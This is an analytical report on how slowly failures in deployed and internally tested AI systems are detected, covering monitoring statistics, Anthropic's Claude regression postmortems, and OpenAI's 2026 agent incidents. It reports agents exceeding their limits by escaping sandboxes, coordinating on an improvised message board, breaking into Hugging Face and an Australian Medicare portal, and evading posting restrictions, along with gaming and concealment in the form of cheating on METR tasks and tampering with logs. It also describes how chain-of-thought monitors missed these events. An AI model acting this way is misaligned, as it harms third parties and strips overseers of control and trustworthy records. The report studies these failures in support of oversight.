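Suppose a grader catches 80% of a chatbot's bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of its good ones. If it flags 12% of all answers, the error rate is (12 − 5) / (80 − 5), or about 9%. Then an update makes the chatbot's mistakes more persuasive, and the grader catches only 40% of them. If 20% of answers are now bad, the grader will flag 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, which is still 12%. An operator who tracks the flag rate would see no change, even though the error rate has more than doubled.

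A grader is more useful when it can check answers against something, such as a calculator or a source document. Otherwise it may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading, especially if the two were trained on similar data. A language model asked to review a Robodebt notice could have pointed out that averaging income is unreliable for casual workers, but it would have needed the payslips to work out what a particular student earned each fortnight.

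### What a few checked answers add

A deployer with enough cases can reasonably expect label-free monitoring to catch broken data feeds and large changes in the inputs within days. If the deployer also knows what kind of change has occurred, it can often estimate accuracy to within a few points. But a steady estimate doesn't prove that accuracy has held.

These methods are also poor at finding faults present from the start, because they look for changes from a reference period. Robodebt applied the same faulty rule throughout, so there was no change to detect. The methods would also have missed the fault in the hospital risk score that ranked Black patients too low, since the score predicted costs as accurately as its makers intended.

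The methods are also subject to the selective labels problem if the reference set contains only approved borrowers or tested patients. Importance weighting, the standard correction, made no difference in Schubert and colleagues' simulation of untested heart patients.

Checking a small random sample of current cases by hand removes much of this uncertainty, because it measures accuracy directly, whatever has changed. Suppose a model has been 90% accurate and its deployer checks 20 cases a week. The table shows roughly how many checks the deployer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm from a single test.

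| Accuracy falls to | Cases to check | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | Just over a week |
| 80% | 85 | About a month |
| 87% | 840 | About ten months |

A few checks a day would therefore catch a serious failure quickly, but a slow decline could go on for most of a year. Overall accuracy can also hide errors that affect a small group, and finding those takes many more checks, as with the cheats the benefits office missed.

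Checked cases can also correct a label-free estimate. Suppose the lender's model has an average confidence of 75% across 10,000 applications, which puts its estimated accuracy at 75%. The lender approves a random 100 of them regardless of the model's advice. The model's average confidence in those cases is also 75%, but it is right in only 45 of them. The estimate is 30 points too high, so the lender should lower it to 45%.

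Li and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample when a shift is severe enough to change how confidence relates to correctness. But the deployer may not recognise such a shift without labels, so there is good reason to check some cases all the time. Labels also helped Leest and colleagues estimate how much performance would improve if engineers repaired a particular fault, though not for every dataset and measure.

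A lack of routine outcome data is a weak excuse for missing a large error if the right answers can be found by checking. If a radiologist can look at a scan again, or a welfare agency can ask for pay records, 20 checks a week would be enough to expose the error. Lenders and courts have a better excuse, because they can learn the truth only by changing some of their decisions.

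## Whether AI companies notice when their own models get worse

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published accounts of two episodes in which it relied on its users to discover a regression, which is a loss of quality in a product after a change to the model or to the software around it. AI companies are a good test of whether resources prevent detection lag. They should notice regressions quickly, because they have data, skilled testers and unhappy customers who can switch to a rival.

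### Three bugs in 2025 and three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the systems that run Claude. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work between servers increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

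Meanwhile, a faulty setting made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious syntax errors in code. New code also exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs to run on particular chips, and this made some servers discard the most likely next word. A workaround for a related problem had masked the fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause of that problem.

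The 2026 episode involved Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and edit software. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 4 March the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", which affects how long the model thinks, because long waits made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it tried to make idle sessions cheaper to resume by deleting the model's old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. Claude then kept working without its earlier reasons for choosing an approach. On 16 April Anthropic told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions, which made its code worse.

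| Change | Start | First complaints | Cause found | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Late August to 4 September | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Not dated separately | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 |
| Discarded words | 25–26 August 2025 | Not dated separately | By 4 September | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 |
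| Lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | A deliberate change | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not dated separately | By 10 April, after more than a week's search | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limit | 16 April 2026 | Not dated separately | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic began investigating the 2025 complaints about three weeks after the routing error started, and had a fix about a week later. That is far quicker than a welfare agency, but slow for a company whose customers were reporting problems.

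### Why a test score barely moves

Suppose a company tests its model on 500 questions and the model normally gets 80% of them right. The score varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A bug that spoils 0.8% of answers lowers the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than half the standard error.

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 79.2% takes nearly 40,000 questions before the change and as many after it, by the formula given earlier for comparing two groups. Asking the same questions both times reduces that number. If the model always answered a question the same way, about 1,000 would be enough, because every changed result would be a right answer turning wrong. But a chatbot's answers vary between runs. If 10% of the results flip by chance, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the company needs about 13,000 questions.

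In the worst hour of the routing error, the score could have fallen by as much as 16 points, which a test of about 120 questions would probably have caught. The real fall was probably smaller, because some misrouted answers would still have been right. If one misrouted answer in five turned from right to wrong, the score would drop by 3.2 points, and the test would need about 2,600 questions to catch it. Statistical noise is therefore a good excuse for missing the error in its first three weeks, but a weaker one for missing it in the days after 29 August.

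Even a large test would have to go through the same routing as customers' requests to detect a drop in the quality customers see. Anthropic ran regular evaluations, but it promised to run them continuously on its live systems only after its models' responses had got worse.

The average also didn't show how unevenly the error affected users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. In the extreme case, an error in 0.8% of requests means one user in 125 gets only bad answers and the rest are unaffected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the episode had at least one message misrouted.

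Counting complaints has a similar weakness. If 1% of normal answers and 10% of answers affected by a bug prompt a complaint, a bug that affects 0.8% of answers raises the complaint rate only from 1% to about 1.07%.

Companies notice outright breakdowns much faster. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the company announced an investigation at 17:29, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Software can count failed requests because each one produces an error message, but a poor answer arrives in the same way as a good one. The stray Thai characters were an intermediate case, because software could have counted them without knowing the right answer. Anthropic has since added a test for them.

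### Why the causes were hard to find

The bugs that degraded Anthropic's models in 2025 each produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Negative reports surged on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change it had made to its servers that day.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Relaxing the rules might have shortened the lag, but it would have exposed many private conversations to find a small number of faults.

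The deleted-reasoning bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

The word limit passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, a 500-question test would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

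### A training error that every chart missed

Faults can also go unnoticed during training. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, Hugging Face's free software library, which many researchers use to train language models by rewarding good answers.

The training method penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference version. To calculate the penalty, the software should weight each token (a word or part of a word) by a ratio:

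ratio = probability under the new model / probability under the reference model

Under one setting, TRL used the average ratio for the whole answer instead of each token's own ratio. If an answer has three tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3, the average is 1.5, so the first token counts for three times as much as it should and the last for half as much.

The training charts looked normal throughout, and the specification of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, exposed the error. Nobody knows how many models the error affected, and Bajaj doesn't measure how much worse it made them.

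An engineer could have found the error by testing the code itself, working out the right weights for three invented tokens by hand and checking that the software's results matched. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a similar criticism from a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought that the code Anthropic published for the compiler bug only reproduced the fault and that proper automated tests seemed to be missing.

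### Whether Anthropic disbelieved its users

Anthropic said that in both episodes, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Some users complain about new models within hours. *'Absolutely Horrendous'* (2026), a post on the AI-critical blog The AI Downside, collected complaints about Claude Fable 5.1 from the day of its release and the day after, when other users were defending it.

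By April 2026, however, Anthropic had data as well as impressions. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions such as opening or editing a file, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She found that Claude had stopped reading widely before it changed code and was making more mistakes. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) quotes her as saying that the tool had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

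Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He thought a display change had probably skewed the analysis. Claude Code had stopped showing users the model's reasoning, so their files would contain less of it even if the model was thinking as much as before. He added that the company had announced the lower effort setting in a pop-up window.

Another user objected that Claude rushed its work even at high effort, and Cherny asked for examples, to see whether the problem was "within variance". A third user sent five conversations. Cherny read them, confirmed from Anthropic's records that the effort setting had been high, and reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. He suspected that the cause was a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how long to think. Anthropic's April report does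 not list that feature among the three causes it gives.

The exchange gives some support to both sides. Anthropic needed the conversations to see what was wrong, but once it had five of them, it found a problem that its tests had missed. Laurenzo's analysis doesn't fully fit the company's account, because it dates the decline from late February, before any of the three changes. The hidden reasoning or the February feature might explain the difference.

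Users have the strongest grievance over the effort setting. Anthropic lowered it on purpose, after its own tests showed that this slightly reduced Claude's intelligence. People who said that Claude felt less intelligent were therefore describing an effect the company had already measured. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that users said they felt "gaslit" by early statements implying that they were largely to blame. Anthropic gave its full explanation on 23 April, about seven weeks after the change. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, but the company denies ever degrading its models on purpose.

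Anthropic discounted complaints less than the officials behind Robodebt did. It had been investigating since early March, and published the causes and credited users with finding them.

### Measuring a model from outside

Outside measurements could settle such disputes, but those from 2026 disagree. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Another security firm, Veracode, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models. The firms measured different things. TrustedSec also counted defects and unfinished tasks, while Veracode compared models with each other, which may miss faults in the software around the models.

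Tracking the same product over time is a better method, but it can mislead too. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", so its behaviour had changed, but its ability to identify primes hadn't necessarily declined.

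Small trackers are also slow to detect declines. An outsider who runs 50 coding tasks a day would need about two months of results before a change and two months after it to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. Anthropic's word limit lasted four days, which is too short for such a tracker to detect a drop of that size. Laurenzo had much more data because she used records of ordinary work, but they came from one user's projects and weren't evidence of how other people fared.

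### What Anthropic changed

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of its live systems and better tools for tracing complaints. Those measures didn't prevent the 2026 episode, but its causes were in Claude Code, not the servers. Anthropic says it could immediately rule out the servers, which may be a sign that the earlier work helped.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, that it will run broad evaluations on every change to the tool's standing instructions, and that it will release any change that might make Claude less capable to a few users first. Gradual release limits harm even if detection stays slow, since a fault that reaches 5% of users for 30 days does about as much damage as one that reaches everyone for a day and a half. But the company still needs a measure that detects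 the fault. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the results looked good despite the problem.

There is little evidence yet that these remedies work. Anthropic removed the word limit after only four days, but it was already investigating complaints when it introduced the limit. InfoQ also reports one user's claim that the limit stayed in place after Anthropic announced its removal. Anthropic also asked two models to review the code changes behind the episode. Opus 4.7 found the deleted-reasoning bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Finding one known bug is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many others the model would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

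Anthropic still depends heavily on people to notice and report bad work. Noticing it may become harder as customers leave Claude to run long tasks alone. One user quoted by InfoQ warned that in automated work a drop in quality stays "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

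## Whether safety strategies can rely on failures being noticed in time

Two common plans for making advanced AI safe rely on people noticing and understanding the failures of today's systems early enough to prevent worse ones. That expectation may be optimistic, since Anthropic took weeks to explain faults that its customers were reporting.

### Learning from releases and from scares

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps so that each step's failures can inform the next. OpenAI argued for it in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, which a developer could prepare for only by treating its current systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it first held back its early model GPT-2. It now expects gradual improvement, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety"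 because a developer can make the next system safer by studying how people use and misuse the current one.

The other plan relies on a warning shot, a limited AI failure serious enough to prompt action before a larger one. Its supporters hope companies and governments that ignore predictions of disaster will respond to a real accident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described an accident of its own as a warning shot "for us and for the world".

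Both plans need someone to see the failure, understand what it means and tell the people who could prevent a repeat. Those people then have to act before much stronger systems are in use.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's 2025 post tipped it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a standard, a long detection lag would favour release, because a failure that nobody has found yet provides no evidence of danger.

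### How far systems advance during a lag

A simple model shows why the length of the lag matters. If capability doubles every *d* days and a failure takes *L* days to come to light, systems will meanwhile have grown by a factor of:

growth = 2^(L/d)

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of progress called the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's latest estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double as about 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. The figure depends on the period chosen. In January, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for models since 2024.

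The table applies these figures to two lags from Allmendinger and colleagues' incident collection. The median lag was 117 days, and a quarter of the lags were 485 days or longer.

| Doubling time | Growth in 117 days | Growth in 485 days |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.5 times | 5.6 times |
| 129 days | 1.9 times | 13.5 times |
| 89 days | 2.5 times | 44 times |

On the middle trend, if a developer took 485 days to discover a fault in a model with a two-hour time horizon, it would by then be working with a model whose time horizon was 27 hours. If discovery took three days, as it did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the time horizon would grow by less than 2%.

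The model leaves out a great deal. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an AI that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The measure is also becoming less reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert reports estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored its cheating on the tasks.

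The lags are uncertain too, because of late database entries and right truncation. The formula also does not account for whether lessons from one model apply to the next. A fix for an old model may work just as well on its successor, in which case the delay does less harm, or the successor may have inherited the fault and given it more scope. The formula also treats investigators' ability to find failures as fixed, although stronger models can help them search records for failures.

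### Danger tests that go off late

Developers can test models for dangerous abilities before release instead of waiting for accidents, but these tests can also lag. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated testers who had to spot when AI systems became able to do tasks that take a person about two weeks.

The length of the tasks that the simulated systems could complete doubled about every seven months, METR's older rate, and Bova tested the systems every three months from 2025 to 2030. Tasks that would take a human twice as long cost about twice as much to run. When the budget was too small, the testers dropped the hardest tasks first.

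Bova compared two ways of scoring the results. The usual approach adds up the share of tasks passed at each difficulty level, weighting harder levels more, and raises an alarm above a fixed score. Suppose a test has four levels, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. A system at the danger line passes 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the tasks at those levels, for a score of 5, so the testers set the alarm at 5.

If they can't run the hardest level, the same system scores 3.8, and the alarm doesn't go off until a later system earns 5 of the 6 points still available. If they drop the two hardest levels, no system can score more than 3, so the alarm can never go off.

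The other approach, METR's, fits a curve to the success rates and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. This can still work when some hard tasks are missing. In Bova's simulations, the curve produced no substantial lag, while the usual score did unless the budget was nearly complete, and the score became increasingly likely to miss the danger altogether.

This is a good reason to record how hard each test question is, but the comparison favours the curve-fitting method because Bova made the simulated systems' success rates follow the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real systems can depart from that curve, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by cheating.

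### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, pursuing a task by taking actions on a computer, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. They reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI gave the dates of these events in a technical report that August.

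| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test whose agents are using the message board; the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
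| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
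| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face recognised the attack by 16 July, at most five days after the compromise began on the 11th. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible. At a doubling time of 129 days, systems would have advanced by about 5% in those nine days, so the failure came to light quickly if the detection lag is counted from the start of the compromise.

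The detection lag is much longer if it is counted from the earlier misbehaviour. OpenAI staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet about eight weeks before the company made the connection. The people who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI's monitoring had produced a signal two weeks before the break-in, and people had traced it to the right test, but they judged it too minor to stop the run. Stopping the run might not have prevented the break-in, which came from tests that resumed after OpenAI had cleaned up the first compromise.

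OpenAI already had a monitor that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for misconduct. The company used the monitor on many training runs but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had since improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

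Accounts also differ slightly on who discovered the break-in. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that staff had not realised the agents had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. The technical report partly reconciles these accounts. OpenAI's alert concerned its own network. On 17 July, the company contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It connected the alert to the break-in only when the two firms later compared stolen passwords and other credentials.

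### Older failures found in the records

The agents' breach of an Australian government website took longer to emerge. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

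OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for more than a third of the 83 days between the breach and the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

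OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because the later Hugging Face incident led it to search the records of billions of past runs. One visible failure exposed others, which supports the hope that warning shots will help. But the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden if the agents in the later incident had been less conspicuous.

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. A case from the end of June published on that date would have taken 108 days to reach the public. That time includes both detection lag and the company's delay in disclosing the case.

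Outsiders found other cases before OpenAI disclosed them. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German coding wiki since mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known about the case for weeks. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled ones already published. A few days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* that researchers had found more sites the agents had reached.

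Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

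Anthropic attributed three of these cases to a mistake by Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta blamed the same contractor for an incident with one of its models. One mistake could therefore affect several companies, each of which would normally see only its own tests. Benefit claimants and Horizon's branch managers were similarly isolated, but had far fewer resources than the companies.

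The known cases can't show how quickly companies usually find such failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that it relies mostly on public reports and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

### What changed after July

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It shut down the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

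That last rule directly addresses the misjudgement of 27 June. But the monitoring may become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra, a stronger model, its written reasoning could reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the most capable public model, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The pause delayed OpenAI's work, but a much stronger system was in public use within four months of the break-in.

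Outside evaluators gained more access. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log agent incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

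Embedded evaluators could shorten both lags, because they may see internal evidence long before the public does and have no product to protect. How much they help will depend on what the agreements let them examine. An evaluator with access only to finished models would not have seen the agents' notes in May.

Governments have acted more slowly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Australia set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

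*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. None had become law by that date, 136 days after OpenAI's announcement. On METR's trend, time horizons would have more than doubled in those 136 days. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Time horizons would grow about 19-fold in those 18 months if the trend held.

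### Whether months are fast enough

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that these failures were noticed within days or months, caused limited damage and led to real changes. Their best example is a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods. In one case described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website.

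OpenAI was monitoring this model and allowed only limited access to it. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and what they missed was minor. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

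This is how iterative deployment is supposed to work, but OpenAI did not apply the lesson widely enough. It published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked other agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It had left the new safeguards off in the hacking tests to measure the models' full abilities. A quick response also can't always undo what has happened. OpenAI soon withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work, though this did no harm in this case.

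Most of the 2026 failures happened during internal training or testing, so a gradual public release would not have caught them. If a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, its developer also has to introduce its abilities inside the company in monitored steps.

Critics can point out that the public learned of several failures late, or only because outsiders found them. A system might also reduce the evidence of its own failures. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs.

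Other kinds of failure may not be discovered as quickly as these were. The agents caused an outage, set off security alerts and attacked a company with its own security team. A model that gave slightly worse advice to millions of people, or made some of them dependent on it, would do none of those things. The defenders therefore have good evidence that break-ins will be noticed quickly, but only weak evidence that slow or scattered harm will be.

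### What developers have to report

The legal duties on developers of the most advanced models, such as California's 15-day reporting rule, are new and narrow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover the 2026 agent incidents. That is plausible, because California's rule covers only incidents that cause death or injury or involve catastrophic risk, and nobody died or was injured in these.

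The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives providers of the most powerful models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear what providers must do when the model that caused the breach was an internal prototype never intended for release, as in the Hugging Face case.

In September, OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing and use. Johnston argued that an expanded law would be more durable, since a company can abandon a voluntary policy.

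Even a broader legal duty to report failures would depend on the company looking for them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* divides the problem into three layers: how the rules define an incident, whether the necessary data are available, and what triggers a report. A gap in an earlier layer affects the later ones. If a 15-day rule had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had first recognised the breach on 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.
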